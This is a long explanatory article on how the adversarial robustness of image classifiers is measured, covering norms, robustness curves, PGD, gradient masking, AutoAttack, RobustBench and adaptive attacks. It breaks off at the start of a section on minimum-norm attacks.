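# How neural network robustness is measured without a universal, fast test

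## What a robustness test has to measure

A neural network's robustness is how well it keeps giving correct or acceptable outputs when its inputs change. A network that sorts photographs almost perfectly in the laboratory can still fail when the camera is dirty, the pictures come from another country, or someone alters a picture to fool it. Before relying on a network, developers therefore want to know its robustness as well as its accuracy, which is the share of labelled test examples it gets right.

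Accuracy is easy to measure by running each example through the network once and counting the right answers, but there is no such test for robustness. Existing methods are slow, cover only some kinds of change, or return a number that may be far from the true value. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the basic definitions come from that work.

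### Three ways an input can change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. The alteration can be very small. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They altered each photograph so that the network chose the class it had originally ranked second. The largest change to any pixel value in a photograph averaged 0.010 of the full range, which is two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

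A random corruption is a change to the input that isn't chosen to make the model fail, such as Gaussian noise, the speckle that can appear in photographs taken in poor light. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, included Gaussian noise among the 15 kinds of corruption in their test set, ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet, an older network, on clean photographs, but only 20% fewer under Gaussian noise.

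A data shift is a change in the whole population of inputs between training and use. Suppose a developer trains a road-sign reader on photographs from Germany and sells it in Japan. The pictures are sharp and nobody has tampered with them, but the signs differ. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces the robustness problem to this gap between training and operating environments. The terms are not settled. DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German standard cited in the survey, groups data shift with noisy signals under "corruption robustness". Data shift is harder to quantify than noise or an attack, because a picture from the new population has no original to compare it with.

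### Four choices behind every score

Anyone who measures robustness has to decide which changes to allow, what counts as a failure, how to look for failures, and how to turn the results into a score. People who decide differently measure different things, even if they all call the result robustness.

A robustness test has to limit how an attacker can change the input, since an unrestricted attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Security researchers state these limits in a threat model, which specifies the changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows about the model, and how many tries the attacker gets. Under the usual rule, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the changed input must stay within some distance ε of the original. This requires choosing a distance measure and a maximum distance, as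 *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) points out, and mathematics alone doesn't determine either choice. For images, a small distance is a proxy for a change that people would not notice. For a malware detector, Carlini and colleagues note, the size of the change may not matter at all, because the altered program only has to evade detection and remain harmful. No test can cover every circumstance, so actual measurements cover far fewer, even though a draft international standard that Wang and colleagues quote defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances".

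A robustness test has to define what counts as a failure. Often any wrong class counts, but in a targeted attack only one particular wrong class does, which makes failures harder to find and the model seem more robust. The test also has to specify what the model's answer is compared with. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines one failure rate that compares the model's answer on the changed input with the true label, and another that compares it with the model's own original answer. A classifier that labels every input a cat is perfectly robust by the second measure because its answer never changes.

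A tester can look for failures by attack, proof or random sampling. An attack searches for a change that makes the model fail. The smallest harmful change is at most as large as any the attack finds, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change makes the model fail on a given input. Sampling tries changes at random and records how often the model fails. This suits corruptions, where the tester wants the average over typical conditions, but it reveals little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so the tester will almost certainly be unable to tell the system from one that never fails, even though an adversary who searches deliberately may find the failing case.

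On ImageNet-C, the same networks' errors on the same pictures can suggest opposite trends in robustness, depending on the scoring rule. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates on each corruption over five levels of severity, divide by AlexNet's total for the same corruption, and average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet gets 100 by construction and ResNet-50 gets 76.7, where lower is better. They also propose a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures to measure only how much the corruptions increase it. On this score, they found that robustness seemed to have declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

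Published evaluations often differ in several of these ways at once. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists inconsistent models, metrics and attack implementations, as well as unequal computing budgets.

### Norms, distances and curves

For attacks on images the usual measure of a change is a norm. Write the change as a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), one for each pixel value or other input feature. Four norms are common:

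- ℓ0 is the number of entries of δ that differ from zero.
- ℓ1 is the total change, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

The change (0.3, 0, −0.4), for instance, has size 2 in ℓ0, 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double its ℓ0 size, but researchers customarily list it with the others.)

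The minimum distance of an input x with true label y is the size of the smallest change that makes the model f fail on it:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

If the model already gets x wrong, d(x) is 0. Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of test inputs on which no change of size up to ε makes the model fail:

ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test inputs)

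Plotting ρ(ε) against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the plain accuracy and never rises as ε grows. (Göpfert and colleagues plot the error instead, so their curves rise.) Researchers usually estimate the curve with attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an attack misses the smallest harmful change, it returns too large a distance, so the estimated curve lies on or above the true one and the model looks more robust than it is.

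Several common scores come from this curve. Robust accuracy at a chosen ε is the curve's height at that ε. The mean minimum distance, which Carlini and colleagues give as another widely used definition of robustness, is the area under the curve.

The Lipschitz constant bounds the minimum distance from below. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

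which means that h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class and picks the highest. Let g(x) be the lead of the chosen class over one rival. If g(x) is 10 and L for this lead is 5, no change smaller than 2 can bring the rival level. Taking the smallest value of g(x) ÷ L over all rivals gives a distance within which the classifier's answer cannot change. The bound is only as good as L, however. A constant that holds for all possible inputs can be far larger than the slope near any particular one, and Weng and colleagues note that the resulting bounds are often very loose.

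### The linear classifier, where measurement is exact

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The slope of this function is the same everywhere, so the Lipschitz bound is exact:

minimum distance = |score(x)| ÷ (dual norm of the weights)

The dual norm is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. For ℓ1 changes, it is the largest absolute value among the weights; for ℓ2, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector; for ℓ∞, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Once the dual norm is known, each further input takes one evaluation of the score and one division.

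Two such classifiers, one with weights (3, 4) and the other with weights (5, 0), can both give some input a score of 10.

| Weights | Distance in ℓ1 | Distance in ℓ2 | Distance in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43 |
| (5, 0) | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |

The classifiers are equally robust in ℓ2. In ℓ1, the one with weights (3, 4) is more robust, because an attacker with a limit on total change does best to change only the feature with the largest weight, which moves the score by 4 per unit against weights (3, 4) and by 5 against weights (5, 0). In ℓ∞, the one with weights (5, 0) is more robust, because an attacker who may change every feature by the same amount can move the score by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit against weights (3, 4) but still only 5 against weights (5, 0). All six distances are exact, so which classifier is more robust depends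 on the choice of norm, and better measurement would not settle it.

Göpfert and colleagues proved that for any single linear classifier, changing the norm stretches or compresses the robustness curve. The amount depends on the classifier's weights, so a change of norm can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. If the boundary between the classes is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. In their example, points lie at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The points all fail at the same ε in ℓ2, but at different values of ε in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

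Testing in ℓ∞ alone is not enough, because the customary limits on the size of a change differ between norms. The ℓ∞ size of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 or ℓ2 size, so a model that withstands every change up to ε in ℓ∞ also withstands every change up to the same ε in the other two. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the customary limits are 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Passing the ℓ∞ test therefore guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the ℓ2 limit.

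The ranking of real networks can change with the norm. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models under each norm by a score that summarizes the whole robustness curve. The model that came first in ℓ∞ came 16th in ℓ2, and the model that came first in ℓ1 came 16th in ℓ∞. But three of the ten ImageNet models in the same study stayed in the top four under all four norms.

### What "universal" and "fast" can mean

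Weng and colleagues wanted a robustness score that was independent of any attack, just as two existing scores for generated text and images are independent of how a system produced its output. BLEU rates a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with human translations, and the Inception score rates generated pictures using a fixed image classifier. The robustness score they developed, CLEVER, estimates a Lipschitz constant near each input from randomly sampled slopes. The analogy with BLEU is imperfect because a robustness score has to cover a vast number of changed inputs that nobody has run, while BLEU grades a translation that already exists.

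"Universal" can mean that a measure applies to any network architecture, that a single number covers all kinds of change, or that results are comparable across tasks, such as between an image classifier and a chatbot. CLEVER applies to any neural network classifier and to every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, but the user has to pick a norm and gets a separate score for each, so CLEVER cannot resolve the disagreement in the linear example.

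"Attack-agnostic" also needs care, because papers use it in different senses. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) call their measurements of a network's internal activity a "natural architecture- and attack-agnostic benchmark". All 48 networks in their experiments share one small design and read handwritten digits, a limit they acknowledge. Their method also compares the internal activity for clean and attacked images, so it still requires running an attack. They use "attack-agnostic" to mean that the same formula works whichever attack supplies the images, while for CLEVER the term means that no attack is used.

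The natural baseline for a test's speed is measuring plain accuracy, which takes one forward pass per input, in which the network computes its answer. Attacks also need backward passes, which compute how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Scionis and colleagues count both kinds and report that AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that serves as the standard test, needed between 183 and 7,566 passes per input at a single ε. The low figures come from models that fail almost at once. CLEVER, in the settings Weng and colleagues used, samples 500 batches of 1,024 slopes for each input and each rival class, and every slope takes a forward and a backward pass.

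| Measurement | Passes through the network per input |
|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 |
| ImageNet-C (15 corruptions at 5 severities) | 75 |
| AutoAttack at one ε | 183 to 7,566 |
| CLEVER, for one rival class | about 1,024,000 |

A score that needs no attack can take over a hundred times as much computation as a strong attack. ImageNet-C takes much less than either, but it gives only an average over a fixed list of corruptions. An exact answer, like the one available for the linear classifier, is even harder to compute for a deep network because the network's slope varies from place to place. Weng and colleagues judged the exact methods of their day workable only for very small networks.

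## Searching for failures with attacks

Researchers usually estimate a deep network's robust accuracy by attacking it on each test image and counting the images it still gets right. Most of these attacks follow the gradient, which a backward pass computes as one slope per pixel.

### Projected gradient descent

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the true class y. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step follows the rule

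x_next = P( x_now + η · sign(∇L(x_now)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry. The step size is η, and P, the projection, returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get its gradient.
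3. Move every pixel by η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Stop if the model now picks a wrong class. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the allotted steps run out.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.50 and 0.99, the limit ε is 0.03, the step size is 0.02, and brightening either pixel raises the loss. The first step gives 0.52 and 1.01, and the projection cuts the second value to 1.00. The next step gives 0.54 and 1.02, which the projection cuts to 0.53 and 1.00. Both pixels are now at their limits, and they stay there unless the gradient changes sign.

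Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 100 steps take 200 passes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with η equal to ε.

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and PGD breaks 400 of them. The other 500 survive, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. Some of the 500 may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, for instance because it got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. A second attack can lower the estimate by breaking more images, but it cannot raise it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that finding the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows.

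### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient leads towards a failure. In some models it doesn't, even though failures exist, which is called gradient masking. Some defences cause this by design. For example, a defence that rounds its inputs has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Networks can also learn gradient masking during training. A network trained on FGSM examples can lower its training loss by making FGSM fail, without becoming more robust.

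*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared networks that masked their gradients with networks that did not. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that four of these networks classified correctly, with each attack limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞. The black-box attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | Black-box attack | AutoAttack |
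|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples (ε = 8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (ε = 16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

The network trained on FGSM examples did better on images altered by FGSM than on clean ones, but it classified none of the images altered by PGD correctly. Gomes plotted the loss of such networks along the direction of the gradient and found that the loss rises sharply near the image and then falls. FGSM's single large step lands beyond the peak, where the network still classifies the image correctly.

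Earlier researchers had listed three warning signs of masking, and Gomes added the last of these four:

- Black-box attacks do better than attacks that use gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- A larger ε does not lower accuracy.
- A many-step attack does far better than a one-step attack.

No single sign reveals every case of masking. For the network trained with gradient clipping, the only sign was the gap between one-step and many-step attacks. Adversarial Interpolation showed almost no such gap, but it still classified 4% of images correctly under PGD with no limit on the size of the changes, even though such an attack could have turned every image the same grey. Gomes also proposed numerical measures of masking that take less computation than a strong attack, such as the average gradient length and the angle between the FGSM and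 PGD directions.

### Large logits and the DLR loss

Masking can come from nothing more than the scale of a network's logits. Cross-entropy turns the logits z into probabilities by the formula p_i = e^(z_i) ÷ (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)), and its gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + (sum over the other classes i of p_i · ∇z_i)

If an image has logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and every term of the gradient contributes. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 doesn't change the order of the classes for any image, so the classifier makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But the second class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to 0, and p_y becomes 1. Every coefficient in the formula is then zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the image.

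This happens in published models. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy against a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and the attack achieved little. They then divided the logits by a constant, which again changed no decision, and the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. With cross-entropy on the original logits, even their improved version of PGD left the model with 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. With a different loss, robust accuracy fell to 41.16%.

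That loss was a form of their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) ÷ (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the logits 2, 1 and 0 it equals −(2 − 1) ÷ (2 − 0) = −0.5. For 2,000, 1,000 and 0 it equals −1,000 ÷ 2,000, which is again −0.5. The constant cancels, so the gradient is the same as before. Adding a constant to every logit makes no difference either. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the model is wrong, so raising it leads towards a failure. (The formula needs at least three classes.)

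An older loss uses only the numerator of the DLR fraction. It avoids the rounding problem in most cases but still grows with the logits. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested against ℓ∞ attacks, the older loss gave robust accuracies up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced other failures of PGD to its step size. The tester must choose it, the best choice differs between models, and the attack keeps using it even when the loss has stopped rising. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if that check left the step size unchanged and the best result has not improved since.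 After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR.

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two existing attacks, all with fixed settings.

| Component | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss on the true class | 100 steps |
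| APGD with targeted DLR | Pushes the image towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces each of the nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 forward passes |

An image counts as a failure if any component attack makes the model misclassify it. The components are deliberately different, because a model that resists one may be vulnerable to another. The next table lists robust accuracy (%) for four CIFAR-10 defences at ε ≈ 8/255.

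| Defence | Reported by its authors | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data (2019) | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Adversarial Interpolation (2019) | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
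| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The four attacks give similar results on the first two defences and very different results on the others. In the k-winners-take-all network, each layer passes on only its strongest activations. FAB did not fool this network on any image, while Square Attack fooled it on most of them.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 that involved no randomness, 48 were less robust than reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from 180 restarts of 200 PGD steps each, or about 72,000 passes per image.

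A lower score than the original tests gave shows that AutoAttack is the stronger test, but not how close its score is to the true robust accuracy. This can be checked directly for a few networks with certificates, because the share of images with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network, the proofs cover 93.32% of images and AutoAttack measures a robust accuracy of 93.96%, so AutoAttack is off by at most 0.64 points. For a small CIFAR-10 network listed on the RobustBench leaderboard, the two figures are 32.24% and 32.64%. Both networks were trained with methods meant to make proofs easy, and AutoAttack may be further off on others. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

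### What the attack costs, and cheaper versions

AutoAttack runs its components one after another, each only on the images for which every earlier component has failed to fool the model. An image on which the first component succeeds needs at most about 200 passes. An image on which every component fails needs 200 for the first, 1,800 for the second and 5,000 for Square Attack, or 7,000 before counting FAB. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues counted up to 7,566 passes per image. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take about 76 million passes, compared with 10,000 for measuring plain accuracy.

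Stopping an attack at its first success doesn't affect the robustness estimate, because one adversarial example is enough to show that the network isn't robust on that image at a given ε. This saves very little computation on images where the attack never succeeds. Other ways of reducing computation make the estimate less accurate.

Attacks with fewer steps make models look more robust. In the figures from Gomes for nine published defences that showed no signs of masking, FGSM, at two passes per image, put robust accuracy 6 to 12.5 points higher than AutoAttack did. PGD with 25 steps, at about 50 passes, put it 1 to 8 points higher. The gap varied enough between models to change their ranking. PGD placed geometry-aware training first, with 66.5% against 65.0% for a rival, while AutoAttack gave geometry-aware training 58.5% and the rival 61.5%. For the two published defences that showed signs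 of masking, 25-step PGD was about 29 and 35 points higher than AutoAttack.

Testing fewer images adds sampling error, which can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. If true robust accuracy is around 50%, the usual 95% margin is about 1 point with 10,000 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 7 points with 200. Gomes's percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200. On that sample, the model trained with extra unlabelled data had 57.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% on the full test set. Adversarial Interpolation had 39.0%, compared with 36.45%. A developer can accept such errors when checking whether a defence works at all, but the leading models on a leaderboard often differ by less.

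On the 15 most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, targeted APGD alone gave robust accuracies within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack's, using roughly a quarter of the maximum compute. But its estimate for k-winners-take-all was almost 14 points too high. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest component for nearly every model. A tester therefore can't know in advance which component is safe to drop for a new kind of model.

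Scionis and colleagues instead looked for better ways to use a fixed number of passes. Their procedure builds a combination from a large pool of attacks by repeatedly adding either a new attack or more steps of one already chosen, whichever brings the largest improvement per pass. Some attacks got only 100 or 200 passes because further steps rarely helped. They then tested the resulting combinations on 13 models not used in the selection, and judged each combination by how close it came to the best result from the whole pool. With 4,000 passes in ℓ2, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 models. In ℓ1 it did so on eight, and on all 13 with 12,000 passes. In ℓ∞, the norm that most published defences target, it did so on at most 10. In a favourable case, then, testers can cut the number of passes by perhaps half, but they still need thousands per image.

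### The RobustBench leaderboard

To make published scores comparable, Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than accept the figures in papers. The attacker has full knowledge of the model. RobustBench uses the customary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits for CIFAR-10 and applies the same limits to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. Each score holds for one perturbation size, and a different size can change the ranking. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the organisers add the lower score in a separate column and rank the model by it.

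In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The model dates from 2024, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The highest robust accuracy was 65.87% when the leaderboard was new, in about 2020, so the record has risen by about 8 points in more than five years. On CIFAR-100, the leading model had a robust accuracy of 42.66% under the same limit in April 2026.

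In 2024, a model with an added component called MeanSparse raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.56% to 59.64%, as measured by AutoAttack at 4/255 in ℓ∞. This figure isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 one, because the attacker may change each pixel by only half as much on ImageNet.

The April 2026 list also gives an idea of how often AutoAttack falls short. Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, 83 have no stronger result than AutoAttack's. Where there is a stronger result, it differs from AutoAttack's by at most 0.13 points for 11 entries and by 0.4 to 11.1 points for the other five. This record is favourable, but some entries may lack a stronger result only because nobody has tried hard to break them. The organisers also exclude the kinds of model on which AutoAttack is most likely to fail.

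### Defences that need their own attack

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. Gradient attacks get no direction from them, and the attacks that work without gradients are weaker.
- Classifiers that make random choices while processing an image. Their gradients are noisy, and the same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
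- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem for each image before answering. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Purification defences, which try to clean an image before classifying it, often fall under these exclusions because many use random noise, repeated optimization or both.

Randomness is the easiest of these obstacles to handle. In their 2020 tests, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD to cancel most of the noise. They had Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. They left FAB out of most of the tests because it stops right at the boundary between two classes, where a slight random variation can make the attack fail. In all nine evaluations of randomised models, robust accuracy was lower than reported, and in seven the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.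 One model's robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. But averaging makes every step take up to 20 times as much computation, and it isn't always sufficient.

For other unusual defences, testers need an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. They might substitute a smooth approximation for a component that blocks the gradient, during the backward pass only. They might also choose a new loss, or find adversarial examples on a related model and try them on the defended one. The score of one k-winners-take-all network fell from the reported 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and to 7.40% under a further attack with 30 restarts of Square Attack. An adaptive attack reduced the score of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

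Recent entries show smaller drops, but they are still large enough to reverse the conclusion. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their average. Another defence adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Both started from models that are also on the RobustBench leaderboard, so the April 2026 lists include results with and without each defence. All figures are percentages for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

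| Added component and original model | Original model, best known attack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading CIFAR-10 model (2024) | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier CIFAR-10 model (2023) | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, on the leading CIFAR-100 model (2023) | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block, on a CIFAR-10 model (2021) | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

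Every addition made its model more robust according to AutoAttack's scores, but less robust according to the best known attacks. Testers attacked MeanSparse using APGD with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For the neural ODE block, they ran APGD on the original model and then used the altered images against the model with the block added. Equally thorough attacks might lower the original models' scores too, so the additions may not do actual harm, but the apparent gains have disappeared. The ImageNet record for MeanSparse is based on an AutoAttack gain of 0.08 points, far less than the 2 to 3 points that the adapted attacks removed on the smaller datasets.

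This work requires expertise because the tester has to understand why the standard attacks fail before changing them, and the reason differs between defences. An early RobustBench page called adaptive evaluations "very time-consuming" and said they could not be standardised. Testers also have no clear point at which to stop. As Gomes notes, a tester who suspects masking but cannot break a model may not have found the right attack.

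### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance for researchers who propose defences and for reviewers who have to judge them. Much of it concerns habits of work rather than particular attacks. A sound evaluation, in their account, has to do the following:

- **State the threat model.** It should be precise enough that an experiment could prove the claim wrong.
- **Assume that the attacker knows the defence.** The defender may keep a small secret, as users of encryption keep a key, but only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for every image qualify. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing expected and observed outputs.
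- **Attack within the stated limits.** If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, a larger ℓ2 change does not refute it. Failures outside the limits are still worth reporting, since they show how little the claim may be worth in practice.
- **Try to break the defence.** Developers who have spent months on a defence tend to believe in it, especially when the first attacks fail. They have to set that belief aside and look for any attack that might work.
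- **Use several different attacks and tune each one.** Default settings suit the older defences on which their designers tested them.
- **Adapt the attacks.** The tester should ask why existing attacks might work badly on this defence, and then modify them or design new ones.

They regard the last requirement as the most important. In their view, resisting attackers who don't know about the defence is a bare minimum, and an evaluation that tests only this has very limited value.

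Croce and Hein found that even papers whose authors tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that worked without tuning for each defence. AutoAttack provided one for ordinary classifiers, but unusual defences still lack one. Croce and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which new adaptive attacks broke many defences that their own authors had already tested adaptively.

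## One perturbation size or the whole curve

Most published scores, including those on RobustBench, give robust accuracy at a single perturbation size ε. Such a score ignores how far each input's minimum distance lies above or below ε. Suppose two models both classify the same four inputs correctly and have these minimum distances:

| Model | Minimum distances | Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | Mean distance |
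|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 12, 12 | 50% | 50% | 7 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 0% | 6 |

B is more robust than A at ε = 4 but less robust at ε = 8. A has the larger mean distance, but a developer who expects no changes larger than 4 should still choose B.

The same two models show why the mean minimum distance equals the area under the robustness curve. A's curve has height 1 up to ε = 2 and height 0.5 from there to 12, so its area is 2 + 5 = 7. B's curve has height 1 up to 6, so its area is 6. The same holds for any model. Each of N inputs adds 1/N to the height of the curve until ε reaches that input's minimum distance, which makes a strip of area d(x) ÷ N. Adding up the strips gives

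area under ρ(ε) = (d(x₁) + … + d(x_N)) ÷ N

The equality needs the whole curve. If a tester stops at ε = 8, A's area is only 5 and B comes out ahead.

### Crossing curves in real networks

The ranking of real networks also changes with perturbation size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* compares small four-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained with different defences. The table gives their robust accuracy (%) under ℓ∞ attacks.

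| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Training on a provable bound | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Wide margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Testing at a few more sizes doesn't remove the problem. The paper proves that, for any two finite lists of sizes with no size in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one wins at every size on the first list and the other at every size on the second. Of the 22 robustness papers it surveys from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one perturbation size.

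Testing at a single ε also gives developers a target. For networks trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures, the robustness curve bends near the ε used in training. This could mean that training moved the class boundaries just beyond the tested size and did little more.

With the whole curve, it is unclear how large a change should still count. The two closest images from different classes are 0.88 apart in ℓ∞ distance for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10, and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Once ε reaches that distance, an attacker can turn one image into the other, so no classifier can resist the change and also label both images correctly. An ε of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for MNIST but too large for the traffic signs. The mean distance has no such cut-off, so a model scores higher for keeping its answer even under changes that alter the true class.

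### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD and AutoAttack run at a fixed ε, so each point on the curve takes another run. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail. One run gives a distance for every image, and the tester can count the images whose distance is above any ε and draw the whole curve.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, built such an attack from PGD by letting ε change during the run. It tries to reduce the lead of the true class, meaning its logit minus the largest other logit, until the lead is negative:

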